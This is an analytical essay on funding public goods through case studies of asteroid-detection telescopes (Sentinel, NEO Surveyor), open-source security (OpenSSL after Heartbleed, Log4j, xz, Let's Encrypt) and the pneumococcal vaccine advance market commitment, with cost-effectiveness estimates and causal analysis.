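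The result depends most on global disasters. Leaving them out cuts the space telescope's five-year benefit from $2.5 billion to $220 million, well below its cost. If 7% of the asteroids over one kilometre are still undiscovered, as in 2011, the chance that one of them hits Earth in a given year is about 1 in 7 million. That averages 112 deaths a year if the impact would kill 10% of 8 billion people, but only 11 if it would kill 1%. Astronomers know the probability of such an impact fairly well, but nobody has observed its effects on the climate and harvests.

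The published estimates also disagree about which effects of an impact pose the most risk. In 2003, NASA's team attributed 53% of the remaining risk to tsunamis and 30% to global effects. In the 2017 update, tsunamis accounted for about 1% and global effects for 95%. Both teams used the same frequency for impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids, so most of the change probably came from their models of the damage. A funder who wanted a more reliable estimate would learn more from research on the effects of large impacts than from a better count of asteroids.

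### Sentinel

In 2012, the B612 Foundation, a Californian nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced that it would build a privately funded space telescope called Sentinel. It would search for asteroids in infrared light from an orbit close to that of Venus. B612 expected it to find half a million near-Earth objects in five and a half years, according to The Space Review.

Sentinel would cost an estimated $450 million, which B612 hoped to raise the way a museum or university raises money for a building. It needed $30 million to $40 million a year to stay on schedule. SpaceNews reported that B612's tax filings showed revenue of about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, a total of 0.6% of the target. B612 spent more than $1.5 million in 2013, so almost nothing was left for the telescope.

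NASA had agreed in 2012 to support the project without paying B612. It offered technical advice and the use of its antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft, help that Scientific American valued at roughly $30 million. In return, B612 would share Sentinel's data with the public clearinghouse for asteroid observations. The news report *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists the milestones: a November 2012 contract with the builder, Ball Aerospace; design reviews in October 2013 and October 2014; and a December 2016 launch.

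B612 had met none of these milestones by July 2014, and NASA gave notice in August 2015 that it was ending the agreement. A spokesman said that development had not started and that NASA could no longer afford to reserve funds for its part. NASA had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on the agreement.

### NASA takes over

A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had proposed a similar infrared telescope, NEOCam, in 2006 and 2010. In September 2015, NASA made it one of five finalists in a competition for planetary science missions. NEOCam did not win, but NASA kept funding studies of it. According to a 2017 SpaceNews report, NASA also considered a version that dropped some of the science and concentrated on finding asteroids.

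The project became NEO Surveyor, and in late 2022 NASA committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion and a launch no later than June 2028. The earlier estimate was at most $600 million, with a launch in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*. At the new price, the return falls from 2.9 per dollar to about 1.8, without adjusting for inflation.

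In May 2026, NASA (2026) said the spacecraft would launch no earlier than September 2027. Engineers were still inspecting its sunshade in October 2026 (NASA, *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected*, 2026). Congress's 90% goal will not be met until some time after the launch, and possibly not before the late 2030s unless telescopes on the ground help a great deal. In the 2017 simulations, with a telescope of this type, the share of risk removed from asteroids under one kilometre reached 87% after ten years and 92% after 20.

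### Can donors pay for a telescope?

Sentinel is weak evidence that philanthropy can define a public good, whatever it shows about philanthropy's ability to pay for one. NASA's advisers and Congress had already defined the good, including the size of the asteroids to look for, and NEOCam existed as a proposal six years before B612 announced Sentinel. A B612 spokeswoman told SpaceNews that the foundation had acted only because "no one else was solving this critical challenge", which was true only in the sense that nobody had paid for a telescope.

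The second half is too broad. Convergent Research's donors have provided almost as much as Sentinel needed, but they spread it over nearly a dozen organisations, each useful without the others. A donor with $5 million could have paid for about 1% of Sentinel, and would have got nothing if the rest was never raised. Donors also had reason to think that the government would eventually pay. Coefficient Giving noted in 2013 that the issue was still on the agenda of NASA and Congress, which suggests a fairly high p0. Some of the donors who turned B612 down may have been right to do so.

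B612 was also less able than NASA to cover a cost overrun. When NEO Surveyor's cost doubled, NASA could ask Congress for more money. If Sentinel's cost had doubled, B612 would have had to raise another $450 million from donors who had already given, or abandon a half-built spacecraft.

B612 has done better with cheaper projects. By 2017 it had moved on from Sentinel to studying small satellites and new detection methods. In its *2024 Asteroid Institute Annual Progress Report* (2024), the foundation reports that it identified 27,500 asteroids by running its software on old observations. The work needed computing power and a few specialists, and the first discoveries would have been useful even if no more had followed.

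Donors could pay for lobbying instead of a telescope, an option that Coefficient Giving raised in 2013 without estimating its cost or chance of success. *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022) estimated that lobbying for asteroid defence would save 1,352 years of healthy life per $100,000, about twice as many as the best charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness. Tan had expected a much lower figure. The estimate comes from a brief study and depends on how likely lobbying is to work, which is hard to know.

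### Did B612 help bring about NEO Surveyor?

B612's defenders can reply that Sentinel worked as a lobbying campaign for a government telescope, even though it failed as a telescope itself. The 2017 figures put the net benefit of a government telescope at about $990 million over five years, after subtracting its $1.2 billion cost and what existing telescopes would do anyway. A campaign costing $2.8 million, B612's total revenue for 2012 and 2013, would therefore pay for itself by raising the chance of such a mission by only 0.3 percentage points. If Sentinel instead lowered the chance by that amount, the expected loss would be just as large.

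There is some evidence that Sentinel delayed a NASA telescope. When Congress pressed NASA's head, Charles Bolden, about asteroid detection in 2013, he said of B612 that "they are doing what we need to do", according to Scientific American. NASA later told an advisory panel that it was re-examining its reliance on the private sector for a space survey. So while Sentinel looked possible, NASA could point to it when asked why it was not building its own telescope. Any delay was probably short, since NASA had passed over NEOCam before Sentinel existed and made NEOCam a finalist within weeks of ending its agreement with B612.

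The evidence that B612 helped is mostly circumstantial. Its campaign drew attention to the missing telescope, and Lu said the foundation would work with Congress as well as NASA. But other things drew attention too. In February 2013, a meteor injured many people in Russia, and the chairman of the House science committee announced a hearing. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, made NEO Surveyor a top priority, according to *NEO Surveyor is confirmed* (Dreier, 2022), published on the society's own site. The expert report that criticised Congress for providing no specific funding also concluded that neither ground telescopes nor networks of small satellites could compete with an infrared telescope in space.

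NASA committed to the mission seven years after it ended the agreement with B612, so these other influences had plenty of time to affect the decision. B612 may have made a government telescope more likely, but there is better evidence that NASA used Sentinel as a reason to wait.

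## Web encryption: OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt

Web security software helps only where somebody installs it, whereas an asteroid catalogue helps every government as soon as it exists. The software also needs repair for as long as people use it. OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt are free products of this kind that served nearly the same users in the 2010s. OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that a few people maintained, mostly in their spare time, until a flaw in it exposed passwords and secret keys in 2014. Let's Encrypt gives websites the certificates they need for encryption. It opened in 2015 and had sponsors before it launched. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs it and counted 762 million websites using it in its latest annual report (ISRG, 2025).

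When a web address starts with "https", the browser and the site encrypt what they send each other, so that a café's network or a government in between cannot read or change it. The site needs encryption software, such as OpenSSL. It also needs a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust, vouches that a particular key belongs to the site's domain name. Without that proof, the browser might be exchanging encrypted messages with an impostor. The conference talk *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) therefore treats encryption and proof of identity as a pair.

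### Heartbleed

OpenSSL dates from 1998. Much email and messaging software used it, and so did Apache and nginx, two of the most popular web servers. Apache and nginx had a combined market share of two-thirds, according to the internet-measurement company Netcraft, which pointed out that not all of those servers offered encryption. News reports in 2014 mistakenly gave that figure as the share of all websites that relied on OpenSSL.

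The flaw was in a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual one. An attacker could send a few bytes and state a length of about 64,000, and the server would fill out its reply with whatever lay next in its memory, which might include visitors' passwords or the site's own secret key. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, notes that ordinary web encryption did not need the feature. OpenSSL released the heartbeat in March 2012 and announced the flaw in April 2014.

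"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that 24–55% of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited websites. The range is wide because many sites installed the patch before anyone could scan them. Netcraft's survey found the heartbeat feature enabled on only 17.5% of encrypted sites, perhaps because the survey covered more small sites with older software.

The fix was a single check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its actual length. The 100 most visited sites were all safe within 48 hours, but 3% of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. Sites also needed new certificates, since an attacker might already have copied their keys. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

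Durumeric and colleagues also tested a cheap way to raise adoption. They split the operators of still-vulnerable servers into two groups and contacted one first, so that they could compare it with the group they had not yet contacted. The message increased patching by 47%, a gain that a funder who paid only for the repair would have missed.

### Two thousand dollars a year

Steve Marquess, who handled the money for OpenSSL, said that its foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Kamp, a programmer who has raised money for free software himself, calculated in *Quality Software Costs Money* that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

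The foundation also earned money from contracts. According to Marquess in *Economics of Free Software* (2014), it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. In Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software*, Kamp put the previous year's income at about €700,000. Each client was paying for something it wanted, such as support for its own type of computer, so the foundation couldn't freely spend what sounds like enough money for several programmers. Some of the work was validation, the testing that American government agencies require of encryption software. According to a profile of Marquess and his colleague Stephen Henson at dotat.at, they began one such project in 2003 and the government's money ran out after six months. Three years later they were still making changes that Marquess thought "silly".

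No contract covered checking the existing code for mistakes. Marquess told NPR's *Who Should Pay To Keep The Internet's Locks Secure?* that only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and the library had never had a complete security audit. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reported a blog post in which he wrote that the project needed half a dozen full-time staff.

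Free-riding explains part of this. Suppose that six engineers cost $1.5 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a flaw like Heartbleed by 10 percentage points. *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cites security experts who said that Heartbleed had probably cost businesses tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity. If the loss was $50 million, the engineers would be worth $5 million a year to all users together, but only $50,000 to a company that bore 1% of the loss. *Heartbleed a Year Later*, in eWeek, gives a journalist's estimate that repairs cost more than $500 million. At $500 million, the engineers would be worth $50 million a year to all users and $500,000 to the company. On either estimate, users as a group should pay for the engineers, but a company with a 1% share would not do so alone.

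Under Olson's theory, the biggest users should still contribute most, since they have the most to lose. Kamp saw the reverse with his own program, Varnish, which speeds up websites. Only one of the large companies that used it heavily gave him money, while a number of smaller ones kept the project going. He thinks the head of a small company is likely to know which free software it runs, while in a large company a request for money never reaches anyone who can approve it. Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source work, similarly told The Christian Science Monitor that when software works well enough, the industry gets complacent and thinks of it as a "maintenance job".

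The response to Heartbleed also suggests that ignorance mattered. Companies had the same incentive to free-ride after Heartbleed as before it, yet a dozen large ones promised money within 17 days. They had learned how much they depended on OpenSSL and how few people maintained it, and reporters were asking them about it. Amazon, Google and Yahoo declined to comment to NPR. Cisco said that it gave OpenSSL no money but that its employees helped with the code, so some large users were contributing work that the donation figures don't include.

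Individuals responded even sooner, giving about $9,000 in about 200 donations in one week. That was more than four times a normal year's total, but only a few weeks' pay for one engineer. Small donors can do more when they know whom they are paying and for what. In 2004, Kamp asked users of the FreeBSD operating system to pay for several months of his work on a specific part of it. He raised €27,000 from 187 donors and had to tell people to stop sending money.

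### What the rescue bought

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Linux operating system, collected the companies' pledges in a new fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each founding member pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $300,000 in total, according to an article reposted from LXer. The Christian Science Monitor named 12 founding members, so the pledges came to $3.6 million. Part of the money was for other projects in the same position as OpenSSL.

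The Initiative paid for two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and for a security audit, according to OpenSSL (2023). The project was grateful but knew the money was a stopgap. The Initiative also supported GnuPG, the program behind most encrypted email. Its lone maintainer, Werner Koch, was going broke when journalists wrote about him in early 2015 (Techdirt, *The World's Email Encryption Software Relies On One Guy*). The Initiative granted him $60,000 for that year, and individuals gave more than €120,000 in a single day after the article appeared.

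The best evidence on OpenSSL's code is James Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), which compares the project before and after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, programmers were making three times as many changes a month, the code had become less complex, and the project had fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden concluded that a count of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of security, since a project that doesn't look for vulnerabilities can have a low count. His comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the attention Heartbleed drew. After April 2014, many security researchers were reading OpenSSL's code who would have done so without the Initiative.

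Staffing is easier to trace.

| Period | Paid staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | One full-time programmer | Contracts for clients' own requests |
| The Initiative's three years | Two more full-time people | Companies' pledges |
| 2023 | Eight full-time consultants | Just over 70 support contracts |
| 2025 | 21 staff at the OpenSSL Corporation | Support contracts |

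The consultants and staff in the last two rows include managers and administrators, so the number of programmers grew by less. Contracts are again the main source of money, but they work differently. Companies renew a support contract each year to get technical help, or repairs for an old version of OpenSSL that everyone else has to abandon. OpenSSL had also tried asking for sponsors and selling individual features, but neither brought in a steady income. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that it took no donations or sponsorships in 2025, that 86% of customers renewed, and that its staff wrote over two-thirds of the project's paid contributions to the library.

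So OpenSSL now sells a private good and spends part of the proceeds on a public one. This success was hard to predict. *Economics of Free Software* reports that its author's company, FSMLabs, had tried since 1999 to give away code and charge for consulting, and could not make it work either. The method also suits OpenSSL unusually well, because many companies need validated encryption and cannot easily switch to something else.

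Support contracts still leave some work for donors to fund. A separate OpenSSL Foundation relies on donations, and in its first annual report it thanked Bloomberg, Microsoft and other sponsors for helping it hire more staff (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). The report also described an audit of OpenSSL that Alpha-Omega paid for. Alpha-Omega is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020 to replace the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Initiative was a fund with three-year pledges, whereas OpenSSF has members, a governing board and permanent staff, all introduced in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

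### Log4j and xz

Two cases since 2014 suggest that many more open-source projects were as critical as OpenSSL than the lawyer Eben Moglen estimated that year. Moglen, whose clients included OpenSSL's developers, told The Christian Science Monitor that there were perhaps six to ten. With so few, a modest fund could have supported them all.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its developers disclosed that it treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker only had to get a server to record the right text, for instance by typing it into a search box. The feature responsible was about eight years old. The Apache Software Foundation, one of the largest open-source foundations, owned Log4j, but it does not pay its programmers, and volunteers with other jobs worked through that December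 to repair the library.

Funders again committed money only after a disaster. In May 2022, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a plan to make open-source software safer for about $150 million over two years, and large companies pledged an initial $30 million. That pledge was more than eight times what the Initiative's founders had promised, so funders had learned something about the size of the task.

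In the xz case of 2024, someone planted a flaw deliberately. Many versions of Linux use xz to compress files, and a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements, while other accounts complained that he was too slow and should share control. Over more than two years, Jia Tan earned enough trust to publish new versions, and in early 2024 put a backdoor into two of them. On some systems, it would have let someone with a secret key take over the machine remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logging in to his test computer was taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

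An audit of xz in 2022 would not have found the harmful code, because it did not exist yet. The weakness was that Collin, a tired volunteer, had nobody else to turn to. Steady pay for him, or for a second maintainer whom the funder knew, might have prevented the takeover, though a patient attacker could have tried the same thing on a project with more money.

Both cases show a limit of the OpenSSL rescue, in which a fund picked out one famous library. A server runs hundreds of pieces of free software, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them, so the server's security is closer to a weakest-link good. A list of six to ten critical projects would probably have left out a logging library or a compression tool.

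### The price of a certificate

OpenSSL gave website owners encryption for free, but they still had to buy a certificate. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the service, reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single domain name in 2015, with prices from $69 to $399. Cheaper offers had drawbacks. StartCom, for example, gave away certificates for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them, which became a problem when Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel theirs.

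The work could be a bigger obstacle than the price. A site's administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain by hand, pay, wait, and install the certificate, which often took more than an hour. The whole process had to be repeated a year or so later. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates were set up correctly, and about 20% of sites let theirs expire before renewing.

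Let's Encrypt removed both obstacles, price and manual work, and Aas and colleagues argue that it could not have removed just one. An authority that gives away millions of certificates cannot afford to have staff check them, so free certificates need automation. Automation also works badly with payment, because a renewal fails when a credit card expires, and a hosting company that runs a million small sites would not buy a million certificates.

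### How ACME works

The automation follows a protocol called ACME, a set of rules for exchanges between computers. A program on the website's server handles the site's side of these exchanges.

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt as its account.
2. It orders a certificate and lists the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt generates a random code and sends it back, with a choice of ways to prove control of each name.
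4. The program usually chooses to put a file containing the code at an agreed address on the website, and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the code is right, whoever sent the order controls the site.
6. The program sends the public key that the site will use for encryption, and Let's Encrypt issues a certificate for it.

The program then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators to automate renewal, since few people want to do it by hand that often. Its staff cannot issue certificates manually, which removes a common source of mistakes.

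Keeping this safe takes continuing work. In early 2018, the researcher Franz Rosén showed that an attacker who shared a server with another site could sometimes fake one of the permitted proofs and get a certificate for that site. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it. In January 2022, it had to cancel about two million certificates because of an error in its own checks. The protocol now has an extension that lets an authority tell servers to renew early, so that a similar cancellation would not take sites offline. After Heartbleed, each administrator had to remember to replace their certificates.

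### Getting browsers to trust it

Two teams had the idea at about the same time. In 2012, a group led by Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, was designing a protocol to issue certificates automatically. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla were leading a project at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to create a free certificate authority. The teams joined forces in May 2013 and founded ISRG to own the result. A donor considering either team alone should have set p0 well above zero, because the other team might have succeeded without help.

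The main obstacle was getting browsers to trust Let's Encrypt. Any competent team can issue certificates, but they are useless unless browsers accept them, and most phones can take years to recognize a newly approved authority. ISRG considered buying an established authority's trusted key, for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, in October 2014, it reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an existing authority, which vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates so that nearly every browser accepted them from the first day.

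Because of the agreement, a site that adopted Let's Encrypt benefited at once, whatever others did. A rival standard called DANE, published in 2012, would also have let sites prove their identity for free, but browsers had to change before it could work. Browser makers and sites each had no reason to adopt DANE until the other did, and by 2019 almost no websites used it. This is a coordination failure like the one over the format for incident reports.

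Let's Encrypt also spread through hosting companies, so it did not have to persuade millions of website owners one by one. About 200 of these companies built it into their services, and many of their customers got encryption without asking for it. Only ten network operators accounted for half of the domain names on its certificates.

### Three million dollars a year

Mozilla, EFF, Cisco and the network company Akamai promised money to Let's Encrypt in late 2014, a year before the service opened. Cisco made its promise within months of telling NPR that it gave OpenSSL no money. Funding for a new project with a clear purpose was probably easier to approve than funding for the upkeep of a library that already worked.

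ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018 and expected to spend $3.3 million in 2019, not counting reserves and donated services. Two-thirds of it went on its 13 staff. The certificates valid in January 2019 covered 155 million domain names, so the spending came to about two cents per name per year. The gain to society comes from the hours that administrators saved and from the sites that would otherwise have stayed unencrypted. The difference between two cents and the $69 or more that other authorities charged is not all a gain, because much of it would have been profit for those authorities.

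ISRG's income now depends less on companies. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of it in 2018. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40%, grants 24% and other contributions 23%, and most of the rest came from Divvi Up, a service for collecting statistics privately. By then Let's Encrypt made up only about half of ISRG's spending. Another ISRG project, Rustls, is a replacement for OpenSSL written in a programming language that largely rules out flaws like Heartbleed.

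Criminals can use free certificates too. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that by some measures more than half of phishing sites now use encryption, many of them with certificates from Let's Encrypt. They argue that browsers are better placed to catch these sites, because a browser can check each page as it loads, while a certificate authority sees a site only when it issues a certificate. That seems right, and phishing sites worked before they had encryption, so the harm H to subtract from the benefit is probably small.

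### How much of the rise did it cause?

In 2015, 30–45% of page loads in browsers were encrypted. Four years later the share had roughly doubled to 72–95%, depending on the device, according to Google figures that Aas and colleagues cite. In ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Aas writes that the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% within about five years and has not changed since. ISRG's annual report gives a starting point of 39%. The lower figure probably refers to an earlier date, in which case encryption was already spreading before Let's Encrypt opened.

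Google and Cloudflare were also pushing sites towards encryption. In 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, gave all its customers free encryption. Google's Chrome browser started to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

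Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 websites that stayed among the million most popular throughout the period, and their counts allow a rough test.

| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | – |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

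In the first four months, the number of unencrypted sites fell by nearly 1,500 a month, although almost none of the sites counted used Let's Encrypt yet. The fastest fall, about 1,700 a month, came in the year after Chrome's first warnings. In a separate count of long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used a certificate from another issuer. If that share also holds for the 30,229 sites in the table, only about 7,600 of them were new to encryption, which is 18% of the total fall of 41,780 in unencrypted sites.

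Measured by traffic, the direct effect looks even smaller. Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because the busiest sites buy certificates elsewhere. If page loads follow the same pattern, its certificates account for about three percentage points of a rise of more than 40 points.

Small sites are very different. Aas and colleagues found that Let's Encrypt certificates were on 58% of all the encrypted domain names they could reach, and that most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never had encryption before. Many of their owners would not have paid $69 a year to protect a blog.

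The causes also helped each other. Chrome could hardly have warned visitors away from every unencrypted site while encryption cost money and took an afternoon to set up, and the warnings led site owners to use Let's Encrypt. The indirect effect of Let's Encrypt on page loads could therefore be much larger than three points. It probably caused most of the increase in the number of encrypted sites and a minority of the increase in encrypted page loads. ISRG fairly says that it "can't claim all the credit". At $3 million a year, Let's Encrypt could have been a very good use of donors' money even if it caused only a tenth of the rise in encryption.

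### Why Let's Encrypt did not need a rescue

Four differences between OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt could explain why OpenSSL had to be rescued. The table also includes the later cases, which help show which differences mattered.

| Project | Routine work automated | Owner | Recurring money for upkeep | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL before Heartbleed | No | A foundation that lived on consulting | About $2,000 a year | None |
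| Let's Encrypt | Yes | ISRG | Sponsors, grants and donors | Share of page loads encrypted |
| Log4j in 2021 | No | Apache Software Foundation | No pay for its programmers | None |
| xz in 2024 | No | One volunteer | None | None |
| OpenSSL in 2025 | No | A corporation and a foundation | Support contracts and gifts | None as simple |

Automation kept the cost of Let's Encrypt nearly level while the number of certificates grew enormously, so it never had to ask sponsors for money in proportion to its growth. OpenSSL couldn't automate its work in the same way because programmers have to read code and judge fixes themselves, at least until AI systems can do more of it. The many flaws that AI found in 2026 have added to that work.

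Having an owner is useful but not enough, since Log4j had one of the best-known owners in open-source software. An owner makes a difference when it can hire people. ISRG employed people to run its service, so it could switch off a faulty proof at once, while Log4j's owner depended on volunteers being free.

A measurable result mainly helps with fundraising. For about its first five years, ISRG could show sponsors a rising graph of encrypted page loads. OpenSSL's benefit is harder to show because it is the disasters the project prevents, and its count of known flaws rises when its programmers do their job well. ISRG's Aas wrote in 2025 that certificate growth now mostly reflects the growth of the web, so a sponsor who judged the service by certificates issued would overrate what it adds today.

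OpenSSL's recovery suggests that recurring money matters most for upkeep. The project's work is as hard to automate and measure as it was in 2013, yet its staff has grown from one full-time programmer to a sizeable team. The evidence is thin, because there are only five cases and they differ in many other ways. OpenSSL was 16 years old and full of code for obsolete computers when Heartbleed was discovered, while Let's Encrypt could start from scratch. Sponsors may also have chosen Let's Encrypt because it already looked likely to succeed.

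Let's Encrypt's income may now be less secure than OpenSSL's. A company can stop sponsoring Let's Encrypt and keep using its certificates for free, whereas it would lose technical support if it stopped paying OpenSSL. Aas worries that people will take a service for granted once they no longer have to think about it. The standard lifetime of Let's Encrypt certificates is due to fall to 45 days in 2028, so an interruption in service would take sites offline sooner.

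## The advance purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

The companies that backed OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt mostly paid teams for their effort, before the work was done, which economists call push funding. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay only if somebody delivers a result. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion pull fund for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, cite an estimate that the bacterium was then killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. All three helped to design the scheme, so they have a stake in its reputation.

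A dose of vaccine is a private good, but vaccinated children are less likely to infect the people around them, and that protection is a public good.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company must spend $300 million on research and a factory before it can make 100 million doses, and each dose then costs $2 to produce. The company breaks even at $5 a dose. An agency that buys for poor countries values the doses at $10 each, so both sides gain at any price between $5 and $10.

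Once the factory is running, however, the company cannot recover the $300 million it spent, and it is better off selling at $2.50 than not selling. If the agency is the only large buyer, it can insist on that price. The company then earns $50 million on its doses but loses $250 million overall. A company that expects this will not build the factory, and the agency will get no vaccine.

This is the hold-up problem. Unlike a free-rider, the agency is willing to pay enough to cover the whole cost, but it has no way to commit to doing so before the company invests. The same fear can lead a company that does develop a vaccine to build too small a factory.

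An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before the investment, to top up the price of any product that meets a set standard. If donors in the example add $4 to a price of $2, the company earns $400 million above its production costs and can afford the $300 million. In return, it agrees to keep selling near production cost after the top-up ends. In the Chicago Policy Review interview *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World*, Kremer contrasted this with strengthening or weakening patents, which improves either the incentive to innovate or access to the product, but worsens the other.

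### What the donors promised

Italy gave $635 million to the fund, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the scheme. According to Gavi's *How it works*, the World Bank held the donors' payments on its balance sheet, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, signed the contracts with manufacturers.

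Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) sets out the terms. A manufacturer received $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 afterwards, with some allowance for inflation. Gavi and the countries that used the vaccine paid the lower price throughout, and the fund paid the rest of the initial $7. Each contract ran for at least ten years and covered at least 10 million doses a year.

Manufacturers earned shares of the fund by promising capacity. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million a year got 15% of the $1.5 billion. A simpler scheme would have paid $3.50 on every dose until the money ran out. But as Kremer and colleagues point out, a bigger factory would then only have brought the money sooner. A company that was the only supplier would have collected the whole fund in about 14 years if it made 30 million doses a year, or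 in about two years if it made 200 million.

To meet the product standard, a vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains found in serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. It had to work in children under two, require no more than three doses in the first year of life, and keep for 24 months in a refrigerator. It also had to be at least about as safe as the pneumococcal vaccine already on the market and pass the World Health Organization's review.

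An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the standard, and nobody could appeal its decision. The panel that chose the committee included Gavi, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two associations of vaccine manufacturers. The committee could relax the standard if no manufacturer could meet it in time, but could never make it stricter. This protected companies from a second kind of hold-up, in which the funder raises the standard after a company has built a factory to meet it.

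### What one contract was worth

The drug company GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, GSK committed to supply 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, at $3.50 each once the top-up ended, and received a $225 million share of the fund. The top-up was also $3.50 a dose, so that share covered it on about 64 million doses. The table shows GSK's revenue if UNICEF bought all 300 million doses and the price never fell.

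| | Doses (millions) | Price per dose | Revenue (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 64.3 | $7.00 | $450 |
| After the top-up | 235.7 | $3.50 | $825 |
| Whole contract | 300 | $4.25 on average | $1,275 |

At full volume, GSK would have received the whole top-up in a little over two years, when it most needed to recover the cost of its factory. The company cut its price to $3.05 starting in 2017, which would have lowered the total by about 5% if UNICEF had bought the same number of doses every year.

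UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 13.5 million of the 300 million doses, made up of 20% of the annual amount in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. At $7 each, the guaranteed doses were worth $94.5 million, about 7% of the possible revenue. So the commitment protected GSK against a buyer pushing down the price, but left it with most of the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

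That risk seems to have affected the price. In 2013, Pfizer, the other early supplier, agreed to cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then $3.30. In exchange, Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of the doses in Pfizer's contracts from 2013 to 2015. The reduction was small, but Gavi got it by taking on risk, without adding to the fund.

### Did the commitment speed up vaccination?

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccine, enough to immunise more than 50 million children a year. Nearly half of the children in those countries were vaccinated by 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India had joined before 2017, when it started in only five states. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives and that, at the initial prices, it cost $83 per year of healthy life saved.

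These figures describe the vaccine, and some countries would have received it without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the rollout with that of rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

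If the comparison is right and the commitment caused the whole difference, the $1.5 billion fund cost about $125 per healthy year. The extra doses added roughly $70, including $1 per dose for distribution, for a total of about $200. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the difference, the total is about $1,300. That is still below the $1,638 that Kremer and colleagues use as the threshold for a highly cost-effective programme in these countries. But a donor who could save a healthy year for $150 elsewhere should have done that instead. The calculation leaves out any gains after 2018, which would lower the cost per healthy year.

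However, a single other vaccine is a weak control group. Pneumococcus kills many children, so health ministries may have been keener on the pneumococcal vaccine from the start. Gavi's summary *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, which reports work by the Boston Consulting Group, warns that other programmes were promoting the vaccine at the same time and that their effects are hard to separate from those of the commitment.

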